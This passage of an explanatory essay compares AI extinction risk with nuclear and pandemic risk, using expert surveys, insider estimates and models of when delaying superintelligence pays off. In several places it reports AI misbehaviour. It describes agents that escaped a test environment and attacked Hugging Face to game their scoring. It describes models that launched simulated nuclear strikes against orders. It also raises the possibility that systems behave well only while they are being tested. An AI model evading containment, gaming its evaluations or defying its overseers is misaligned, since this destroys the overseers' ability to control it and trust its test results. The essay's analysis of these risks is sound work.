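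AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that researchers gave similar answers to four versions of the question in 2023, so the 10% median doesn't depend on one bad wording. Wording affected answers about timing much more. In the 2024 survey, the median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

The response rate is a bigger problem. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers, and only about one in ten replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract people unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve. The survey probably included too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less of their work.

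AI researchers rarely mention extinction when they describe their worries in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of such answers, most of which concerned more immediate social problems. The answers are good evidence of what researchers think about most often. But someone who worries about misinformation every day can still put the risk of extinction at 10%, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

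In October 2026, the news website Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found it very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, and respondents could have taken "plausible" to mean anything from 1% to 50%.

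### What people inside the companies say

People who work on AI safety at the leading companies often give higher figures over much shorter periods. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, publicly agreed with him. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Over the same period, the nuclear experts' median estimate implies a 2.4% chance of a war that kills 10 million people.

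Others in the field are even more worried. Irving (2026), who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

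These figures can't be averaged, because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions about what governments do. They also come from people who chose to speak. Palisade Research interviewed 22 current and former employees of the leading AI companies and had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania described the project in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

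Insiders know about unreleased systems, so their alarm is worth taking seriously. But neither they nor outsiders can observe how often superintelligence kills the people who build it. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

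### A released model and a future superintelligence

Anthropic's official assessment sounds very different from Hubinger's. The company rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September 2026.

The two judgements are compatible because they concern different systems. A system card covers one model, whose developer has measured its abilities and put safeguards in place. Hubinger's estimate covers everything anyone might build in the next ten years, including systems that improve themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was also referring to later systems when he told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

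Small risks from individual AI models can add up. If companies released 40 advanced models over several years, and each had a 0.25% chance of causing a global catastrophe (both numbers are invented), the total risk would be about 9.5%. AI is therefore partly a state risk, meaning a risk that accumulates the longer the world is exposed to it. The risk per release would probably also rise as models became more capable, so a low risk rating today is weak evidence about later models.

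Developers also have a commercial interest in a low rating, and outsiders can check the rating only as far as developers allow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, relies on company policy for access. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but no law yet gives them the powers that bank examiners have.

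### No past case, but systems to test

Estimates of AI risk rest on less evidence than estimates of nuclear risk. Nuclear forecasters can study two bombed cities, decades of crises and many false alarms. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often one escapes control. The lack of AI catastrophes so far is almost no comfort, because the systems people fear most have not existed.

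But researchers can run experiments on AI that nobody could run on nuclear war. They can put a model in thousands of artificial situations and examine how it behaves, then change its training and try again.

Bostrom models what such tests could achieve. He supposes the first AGI is equally likely to have any of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system fails each test with probability equal to its true risk, so one with an 80% chance of causing disaster fails 80% of the time. Passing one test lowers a system's estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, even if nobody has improved it.

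Tests of this kind are good at catching terrible systems but poor at separating fairly safe ones from moderately dangerous ones. Ten passes in a row are only about three times as likely if the risk is 10% as if it is 20%. This is a serious limit, because that difference is enormous when everyone's life is at stake. Bostrom adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

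The model also assumes that a dangerous system will not hide its dangerous behaviour during tests. A system that recognised a test could behave well until its developers released it, in which case even a long run of passes would be little evidence that it was safe. As his title suggests, Irving fears that we will not be able to answer the most important questions about AI until it is too late.

### Is safety work keeping up?

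The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly people make AI safer. McAleese guessed that a year of research would remove one percentage point of risk, but he had no measurements to base this on, and nobody has produced a reliable figure since.

There is some evidence that AI can speed up the work. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Safety researchers use many of the same skills and tools, so their work may be going faster too. They also have much more capable systems to study than when McAleese wrote.

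But METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and safety research has few of those. Researchers can easily test whether a program runs faster, but they often can't tell whether a model has good intentions or has learned to look as if it does. AI may therefore speed up the development of more powerful systems more than it speeds up safety research. Outsiders can't properly judge even METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report as commercially sensitive.

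The risk depends more on how fast safety work moves relative to AI development than on the speed of either alone. Suppose that AGI is six years away at the current pace, that the risk starts at 20%, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk when AGI arrives is then about 10.6%. If only development doubles in speed, AGI arrives in three years with a risk of about 14.6%. If safety work doubles in speed too, the risk is still about 10.6%.

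The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei suggests that control has not kept up. It happened in July, after OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment where the company was testing them. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could beat it.

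The agents pursued a narrow goal by means that their developers had not authorised, which is the kind of failure that alignment researchers have long predicted. Nothing in this account suggests that they aimed to harm people. The failure is especially worrying because it happened during testing, which is supposed to be the safer stage. But the company discovered the attack, let outsiders investigate and gave other developers a chance to learn from it. One incident can't show whether alignment is getting better or worse relative to what AI can do.

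### What extra time would achieve

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, which he calls a "safety windfall". He expects progress to fall back to its pre-AGI pace after a little over a year, and to become very slow several years later. On this view, waiting a year just after AGI arrives is worth much more than waiting a year now.

The claim is plausible, but Bostrom assumes the sizes of these gains, and his basic model allows AI to cause a catastrophe only at launch. The July attack suggests that a powerful system could do harm while researchers were still studying it. Amodei's plan to slow down before AGI avoids some of this danger, since today's models are less able to overpower the people testing them.

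A pause reduces AI risk much less if nobody does safety work during it. If the risk again starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, ten years of waiting reduce it to about 7%. If safety work removes only a hundredth each year, they reduce it to about 18%. In the second case, AI risk has fallen by less than two percentage points, and the world has faced a 2.4% chance of nuclear catastrophe at the experts' rate. Extinction would still be much worse than most nuclear wars, but the case for waiting is far weaker.

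Extra time can also help people who don't do technical research. In the institute's 2026 survey, both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. The experts gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. If those forecasts are right, at least one of these governments is much more likely to have experience of restricting AI releases if superintelligence arrives in 2034 than if it arrives in 2028. However, governments may act only after dangerous models appear, in which case delaying the models would also delay the restrictions.

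The 2026 survey provides the most direct, though imperfect, estimate of how much slowing AI progress would reduce the risk. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. This difference of eight percentage points equals the tournament experts' estimate of nuclear risk by 2100, which used the same threshold.

Only part of that difference would come from having more time. Progress might be slow because powerful AI proves very hard to build, in which case the risk would be low whatever anyone did about safety. A deliberate slowdown would not make the technology harder to build, so it would reduce the risk only by the part of the eight points that comes from better preparation. The institute did not ask how large that part is.

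Even a small part of that difference could be enough to justify a delay. The tournament experts' forecast of 8% by 2100 implies a nuclear risk of about 0.11% a year, or 1.1% over ten years. If a ten-year delay lowered the risk by more than about 13% of the difference between the rapid and slow worlds, it would prevent more catastrophes of this size than the added nuclear risk would cause. This holds even if superintelligence would have ended the risk of nuclear war on the day it arrived.

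## Whether better AI would lower nuclear and other risks

Some of the comparisons so far have assumed, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would end the risk of nuclear war on the day it arrived. Optimists have suggested several ways it could do so, from checking compliance with treaties to governing whole countries. Most of these need only specialised software or models that companies already sell, so they are a poor reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

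### Watching for weapons

The best-established benefit is monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes several uses that have already begun. The organisation that monitors nuclear testing uses software that learns patterns from examples (machine learning) to tell explosions from earthquakes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is applying AI to remote monitoring. Intelligence agencies use software to search trade and shipping records for signs of a secret weapons programme.

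These tools help stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons. AI's role in checking the arsenals of countries that already have them is mostly a proposal. New START's inspections have ended, and Russia opposes intrusive new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests using satellites instead. Each country would open its missile silos as satellites passed overhead, and AI would help find and count bombers in the images. The satellites could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, so a warhead count would give only an upper limit.

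*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the size of very small nuclear tests from gamma-ray measurements. Inspectors could then enforce a limit on the size of tests, which might be easier to verify than a total ban.

Better measurements can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The article, which is about monitoring AI development, also warns that better AI analysis reveals more of a country's secrets as well as more cheating. This problem is at least as serious for nuclear weapons. Software that helps inspectors count mobile missiles can also help an attacker find them, so a country that relies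 on hiding its missiles may reject the software.

Allison and Herzog modelled the contest between hiding a nuclear weapons programme and detecting one. The ability to hide starts at a score of 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The ability to detect starts at 50 and improves in steps, reaching 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with a crash programme that starts within a year. The table shows how many secret attempts to build a weapon would escape detection over ten years if one attempt begins every twenty years on average.

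| Time for the ability to hide to double at first | Ordinary upgrades | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

A crash programme almost eliminates the danger if AI progresses slowly, but barely affects it if AI progresses very fast. The danger grows if weak detection leads more countries to try. If more countries do try and AI progresses at the fastest rate, the chance that at least one attempt escapes detection is 76% with ordinary upgrades and 59% with the crash programme.

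The last row follows largely from the assumptions. Detection improves at the same pace in all three rows, as if AI helped only the countries that are hiding something, and even the crash programme leaves detection far below the ceiling of 120. Allison and Herzog chose this assumption because companies improve general-purpose AI to make money, while inspectors have usually received better tools only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. This describes the past well, but governments could decide to equip inspectors sooner.

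### Filtering false alarms

Missile warning systems have used a simple kind of AI since the Cold War. It follows rules that its developers wrote, so its behaviour is predictable, according to SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm. The newer idea is to add machine learning. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives the optimists' case that AI can process a lot of sensor data quickly, so it might produce fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks. This would reduce the risk of accidental war and make a surprise attack less tempting.

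Nobody can properly test this claim. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that developers have no data from a real nuclear conflict to train a system on, and that its errors may look convincing. Developers can use recordings of missile tests and space launches, but an attack might look quite different.

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 shows that such a filter would need to account for an enemy's aims as well as sensor errors. As Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains, the Soviet system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov was suspicious partly because the system was new and partly because it reported only five missiles, which made no sense as the start of an American attack. Machine learning might have recognised the sunlight, but Petrov's doubt about the number of missiles depended on knowing what an enemy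 would want.

Real attacks are also so rare that most alarms from even an excellent filter would be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system examines 1,000 suspicious signals a year and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of them as an attack, while a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. False alarms then outnumber real attacks by 100 to one. If AI cut false alarms to a tenth, the ratio would still be ten to one, so officers would need to remain as sceptical as Petrov.

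Officers might find it harder to recognise false alarms as they come to trust AI more. Suppose AI reduces serious false alarms from one every ten years to one a century, but officers recognise only 90% of them instead of 99%. The chance of a mistaken launch would still be 0.1% a year. One precaution would be to let the AI cast doubt on an alarm but never raise one by itself, though an enemy could try to exploit that by making a real attack look like a false alarm.

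### Forecasts and advice in a crisis

AI models have become good forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, by a small margin on its running test, ForecastBench. The superforecasters had an error score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101, while someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The institute expected models to catch up around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

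A government could use such a model to monitor dozens of disputes at once and notice early when one is becoming dangerous. This doesn't require superintelligence. But ForecastBench scores models on questions whose answers soon become known, and nuclear escalation provides almost no such feedback. A model that matches superforecasters on elections and share prices may be no better than they are at predicting what a cornered leader will do with nuclear weapons.

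AI could also help leaders choose a response. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president who has just learned of an incoming attack will never have hours to think or a large team of experts at hand. AI could prepare options suited to the situation, and to be useful it only has to improve on what the president would otherwise have in those few minutes.

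This is the right comparison, but the choice of adviser may also affect how much time there is to decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that military AI will shorten that time, and that a computer-generated list of options may omit more creative solutions. If both sides use AI to act faster, each may come to need it to keep up with the other.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how researchers placed twelve models in simulated crises. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models with more reasoning ability did no better. These were games, like the ones Payne ran, but the results don't support the hope that a more capable AI adviser will automatically be more restrained.

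AI might do more good by helping rivals communicate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how smaller wars could draw in the great powers. It argues that leaders' efforts to contain such wars, rather than a low level of danger, kept them from leading to a great-power war during the Cold War. It predicts that AI-generated disinformation will make containment harder. Better warning and communication tools could offset or even reverse the damage if governments deploy them in time.

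### Reaching agreements and keeping them

AI systems have shown some skill at bargaining. In 2022 Meta's Cicero finished in the top 10% of regular players in an online league for *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Two years later, Google DeepMind tested a system that drafts statements for groups whose members disagree. British participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

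But nuclear talks seldom fail for lack of good wording. After the Shenzhen summit, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* listed several modest steps that the United States, China and Russia could take. They could warn each other before missile tests. China could open a round-the-clock crisis centre, like the American and Russian ones that helped to reassure Moscow on September 11, 2001. All three could promise to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers, a limit that China is unlikely to reach. None of these steps requires AI, yet the three leaders set no timetable for talks, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, and China has repeatedly resisted a three-way deal to reduce arsenals.

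AI could help more when both sides want a deal but can't check compliance without seeing each other's secrets. Two governments could build an AI inspector together and let it examine the secret material. It would report only whether each side had kept its promise, and the governments would then erase it. This could keep inspections from revealing too much, but it is only an idea.

Both governments would first have to trust the AI inspector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI with a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the very similar SS-25. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and experts from either country could check the result. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do. Progress in alignment might eventually provide one, which is a reason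 to do more safety research before relying on AI to enforce treaties.

### Rule by an impartial superintelligence

Macias hoped for a superintelligence that would govern, or at least guide governments. Bostrom describes a more modest role for an aligned system, which would predict the consequences of major decisions and help countries coordinate to avoid war. Unlike the other benefits, government by AI would probably require superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that AI could make nuclear decisions more rational, but warns that a less capable system might overlook things people understand by intuition, and that an adversary might manipulate it.

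A nuclear-armed government might accept such a ruler because it trusted the system or because it had no choice. An American or Chinese developer would probably have built the system, so other governments would find it hard to trust. They would have to believe that it had no hidden loyalty to its makers, and nobody yet knows how to prove that. Russia and China would see impartial rule by an American system as much like rule by the United States.

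Governments are reluctant to cede control to AI, and according to AI Frontiers, it is unlikely that any will let a machine make even the launch decision. Promises about AI are also easy to weaken. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports that a year after Xi agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons, a Chinese policy paper referred only to human control over "relevant weapon systems".

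If a superintelligence could disarm other countries, their consent might not matter, but the prospect of being disarmed could provoke the preventive war that Cotton-Barratt fears. The danger would be greatest just before disarmament, so the benefits of the eventual peace have to be large enough to justify that risk too.

The main nuclear powers could avoid some of this by designing the system together and giving each government a veto over the system's goals. That would take years of unusually close cooperation. Governments capable of it could probably also agree on crisis centres and missile limits, which would lower the risk sooner. Not every nuclear power would need to join, but any that stayed out, perhaps North Korea, India or Pakistan, could still start a nuclear war.

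### Pandemics

AI might reduce the risk of extinction more by preventing pandemics than by preventing nuclear war. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war.

AI can help detect outbreaks early. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage, including that of germs nobody is looking for, and software can then search for sequences that are new or spreading quickly. Pilot programmes already do this, and expanding them would depend more on money and laboratories than on better AI.

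AI can also help to design vaccines, but design seldom takes the most time. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, because the company had to test it and build up production. Even a superintelligence that designed a perfect vaccine in a minute would need factories and a way to show people that the vaccine was safe.

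The knowledge that helps a vaccine designer can also help an attacker. In a test of practical laboratory knowledge published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities. Answering questions is much easier than doing the work, so this doesn't show that a beginner with a chatbot could make a biological weapon. But it suggests that a lack of expertise will be less of an obstacle than it used to be.

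In a more hopeful case, reported in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer and found that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed many of the new versions. The team then worked with the suppliers on a fix, after which the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This defence succeeded partly because the team found the weakness first and kept it secret until there was a remedy. With rapid AI progress, defenders would have to keep finding and fixing such weaknesses, with less time for each.

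Some defences give an attacker nothing useful. Good masks and clean indoor air, for example, work against many airborne germs, including engineered ones.

### Food after a disaster

AI could help feed the survivors of a nuclear winter by predicting the new weather and matching crops to it. Specialised crop and climate models, which are already in common use, could do this without superintelligence. However, nobody has tested AI planning on a disaster of that scale.

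Much of the planning also doesn't depend on AI. Jehn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that seaweed farms in the tropics could expand within 9 to 14 months to provide the equivalent of 45% of human food demand, spread across food, animal feed and fuel. The harder problems would be finding enough rope, boats and fuel, and persuading countries to keep trading.

A nuclear war might also destroy the AI, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and working networks, and many are in countries that would be targets. AI would therefore do the most good by helping people prepare detailed plans beforehand and store them where they could still be read afterwards.

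### Benefits that arrive after the dangers

A single government or company can start using AI in dangerous ways as soon as it wants to, but many protective uses require rivals to cooperate. Allison and Herzog warn that promising detection software may sit unused for years while inspectors validate it and governments argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets. In their model, when concealment improves quickly, introducing an upgrade two years earlier reduces risk more than making the upgrade twice as large does.

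Nuclear agencies also have other priorities. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the White House, says people in the field ask why they should spend time on AI when they already have so many practical problems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand AI.

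Military research could move much faster than these institutions. OpenAI describes a scenario, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, sensors would be far ahead of anything navies had planned for, and the last of America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines would not yet have begun its first patrol.

The order of events can determine whether AI lowers the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and that AI first doubles it to 1%. Five years later, governments adopt protective tools that reduce it to 0.25%. The first five years add about 2.5 percentage points of risk. Each year with the tools removes 0.25 points, so offsetting the increase takes ten years. If governments adopt the tools after two years, it takes four.

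Faster AI development helps only if it brings forward the protection more than the danger. Developing the tools sooner may not do that, because deciding to use them is often the slowest step.

### Speeding up only the protective technologies

Differential technological development offers a way to seek these benefits without rushing towards superintelligence. Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He doubted that anyone could stop a useful technology forever, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. The order matters because, for example, a vaccine is worth much more if it arrives before the disease.

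Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a similar position in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where the *d* stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised". He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants to favour the kinds that make defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, secure software and local supplies of food and energy. He prefers decentralised defences because a central authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them.

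For nuclear risk, this approach would mean funding better test monitoring and the reviews of nuclear systems that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends. The Arms Control Association suggests another defensive measure, automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use. Useful tools can be narrow. The software that distinguishes earthquakes from explosions, for example, can improve without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence.

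Critics reply that the most capable AI is general, so protective and dangerous abilities develop together. Allison and Herzog give the example of companies training models broadly in mathematics, science and programming to make them useful to more customers. A model built for office work or drug discovery therefore also gains some knowledge relevant to nuclear weapons. A company that held back general models to avoid this would also hold back some of the best tools for finding software flaws or designing medicines.

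This is a strong objection to the idea that researchers can choose to make AI that is good only at defence, but it is a weaker argument for developing AI faster. Developers can give defenders access to a powerful model before releasing it to everyone else, and they can refuse some requests. Governments can also get much more protection from existing models. For example, an inspector who has waited years for permission to use today's software will gain little from a more powerful version next year.

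But defence may not keep up if general AI improves very quickly. In Allison and Herzog's fastest case, limits on AI models and on trade in sensitive equipment reduce the danger more than further spending on detection. Buterin came to a similar view about AI as a whole. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he proposed that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if superintelligence seemed dangerously close, to give defenders time to prepare.

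## When speed lowers total risk: the models and their numbers

A pause like the one Buterin suggests would leave the world exposed to nuclear war for longer. Several published models help show when such a pause stops being worthwhile. The formulas below come from those models, but most of the numerical examples are new calculations.

### How long to wait

The simplest rule is to compare the benefit of another year of safety work with the risk of waiting another year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) credits this rule to Binder (2021) and Bostrom. Bostrom counts years of life for people alive today, while Binder's version maximises humanity's chance of survival.

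Let *λ* be the yearly hazard rate of existential catastrophe from everything except AI. *S*(*t*) is the chance that humanity survives those dangers until year *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that a superintelligence built in that year is safe. The model assumes that an unsafe superintelligence kills everyone and a safe one ends all other existential risks. So:

chance of a good outcome = *S*(*t*) × *p*(*t*)

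Each year of waiting reduces *S* by a fraction *λ* and raises *p* by a fraction *p*′/*p*, where *p*′ is the yearly increase in *p*. Humanity should therefore wait while *p*′/*p* is greater than *λ*. If another year of research would raise the chance that a superintelligence is safe from 90% to 91%, then *p* grows by 1.1%. The extra year is worthwhile if the other dangers carry a risk below about 1.1% a year.

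Now suppose the risk from AI starts at *r*₀ and falls continuously at a rate *α*. The rule becomes:

build when AI risk reaches *λ* / (*λ* + *α*)

years to wait = (1/*α*) × ln[ *r*₀(*λ* + *α*) / *λ* ]

If the second formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to build at once. The table uses a starting AI risk of 10% and a rate *α* of 10% a year.

| Danger other than AI | *λ* | Build when AI risk reaches | Wait | Chance of a good outcome after the wait |
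|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk of 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| Nuclear war at 1% a year, every war final | 1% | 9.1% | 1 year | 90.05% |
| Nuclear war at 1% a year, each destroying 5% of future value | 0.05% | 0.5% | 30 years | 98.0% |

Building at once gives a 90% chance in every row. The first row is close to the total of Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI. With his figure for nuclear war alone, 0.001% a year, the best wait would be 69 years.

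Most of the case for building AI quickly in this model comes from assuming that any nuclear war would destroy humanity's entire future. The last two rows use the same chance of nuclear war and differ only in how much of that future a war destroys. The best wait before building is about a year if each war destroys all of it, and 30 years if each war destroys 5%. Someone who wrongly assumed total destruction would build when the AI risk was still 9.1%, and would have a 90.9% chance of a good outcome instead of the 98% available.

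A 30-year wait still means a 26% chance of at least one nuclear war. If only people now living count, a war that killed 2 billion of the 8 billion would give a *λ* of 0.25% and a best wait of 14 years. This calculation ignores deaths from ageing, which are why Bostrom prefers speed.

### How robust the answer is

The rate of safety progress matters as much as the nuclear risk, and nobody has measured it. With a starting AI risk of 10%, the best waits are:

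| Yearly rate at which AI risk falls | *λ* = 0.05% | *λ* = 0.1% | *λ* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 years | 10 years | no wait |
| 5% | 46 years | 33 years | no wait |
| 10% | 30 years | 23 years | 1 year |
| 30% | 14 years | 11 years | 4 years |

As in Bostrom's results, the best wait can be shorter when safety progress is very slow or very fast, so the longest wait in the middle column comes when safety progresses at a rate of 5%.

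A higher starting AI risk makes the best wait much longer. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 17 years, even with a 1% yearly chance of a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers. So a person who shares Irving's view of AI and Macias's view of nuclear war should still not rush AI development.

The formula also assumes that research can eventually bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. If some of the risk is unavoidable, waiting helps less. Suppose half of the 10% risk is permanent and the other half falls by 10% a year. At a *λ* of 0.1%, the best wait is then 17 years, down from 23.

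Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the early years, so getting the date slightly wrong makes little difference. With a *λ* of 0.1%, waiting ten years raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 95.4%. Waiting another 13 years adds only 1.3 percentage points. Governments could therefore start with a short delay and decide later whether to extend it.

If a safe superintelligence would leave some nuclear risk in place, *λ* should include only the risk it would remove. For example, if it would halve a 1% yearly risk of final nuclear war, *λ* is 0.5%, and the best wait rises from one year to about seven.

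### Why a threatened government would build sooner

A government may accept more AI risk than is good for humanity, even if it agrees with everyone else about the probabilities, because a nuclear war that destroyed its country would leave most of the world's people alive. The government might therefore use a *λ* of 1%, while humanity as a whole should use 0.05%. If safety improves by 10% a year, the government would build once AI risk fell to 9.1%, although waiting until it fell to 0.5% would be better for humanity. If a crisis made the government fear a 5% yearly chance of destruction, it would accept an AI risk of 33%.

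Other countries would share the risk of extinction without having agreed to it. The problem is worse if two governments fear each other, because each may also expect the other to build first.

Publishing safety research could sometimes backfire for this reason. Suppose AI risk is 12%, so the frightened government is still waiting. A new technique then cuts the risk to 8%, and the government builds immediately. This is no worse if it would have built anyway a little under three years later, when the risk reached 9.1%. But it is worse if those years would have produced an agreement to wait until the system was much safer. This danger makes such agreements worth pursuing alongside the research, but it is a poor reason to keep useful safety techniques secret.

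### Passing through danger more quickly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine a broader kind of acceleration, in which all technology advances faster. In the simplest version of their model, the hazard rate *δ*(*A*), or yearly chance of existential catastrophe, depends only on the current level of technology, *A*. A given level might include the ability both to engineer a virus and to make a vaccine against it.

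Cumulative risk, *X*, is the total of the hazard over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is *e*^(−*X*). Trammell and Aschenbrenner then count by levels of technology where most people would count by years:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ [*δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ*] d*A*

Here *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. Each level of technology adds its hazard, multiplied by the time the world spends there, to the cumulative risk, so moving through a level twice as fast halves the amount it adds. For example, a hazard of 0.5% a year over 40 years gives a cumulative risk of 0.2, or an 18% chance of catastrophe. If faster progress shortens the period to 20 years, the cumulative risk falls to 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe to 9.5%.

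Faster progress can therefore make the next few years more dangerous and still reduce the total risk, because the safer years that follow arrive sooner. Stopping technology makes an eventual catastrophe certain in this model, since the hazard stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to the conditions of 1924. Each year might be safer at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

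Speed helps only if safer years are coming. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any pace. In this simple model, a higher peak in danger makes a quick passage more valuable, although a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that a very high peak, which AGI might bring, would defeat the argument. The commenter's better suggestion was that people could spend more on safety to lower the peak without changing the rate of growth.

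### Richer societies and safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect risk to fall eventually. They imagine a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up to reduce risk. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, and the future they could lose becomes more valuable. The planner accepts rising danger at first but later spends so much on safety that the danger falls. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern economists have described for pollution.

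This gives humanity a chance of surviving forever only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough as people grow richer. The example uses standard economic values for that rate and starts in 1949. In it, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in roughly 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival from now on is about 65%. If technology jumped ahead ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

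That is a small gain for such a large acceleration. An additional one-time risk of 1.1% would cancel it. If faster AI brought the benefits of ten years' growth but raised the chance of fatal AI from 10% to 12%, survival would become less likely.

The benefits of speed may also come too late to reduce the risk from AI. Aschenbrenner announced an early draft of the work in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), and a reader who broadly defended it admitted that the long-term benefits would never arrive if AI ended civilisation first. In the later paper's example, the hazard would not begin to fall until around 2050, later than many current forecasts for superintelligence.

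### Rivalry

The argument about wealth assumes that somebody chooses safety spending for the whole world. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that this assumption leaves out most of the problem. A world that chose its spending collectively would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars and have no nuclear arsenals. Countries buy them because they fear being conquered, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

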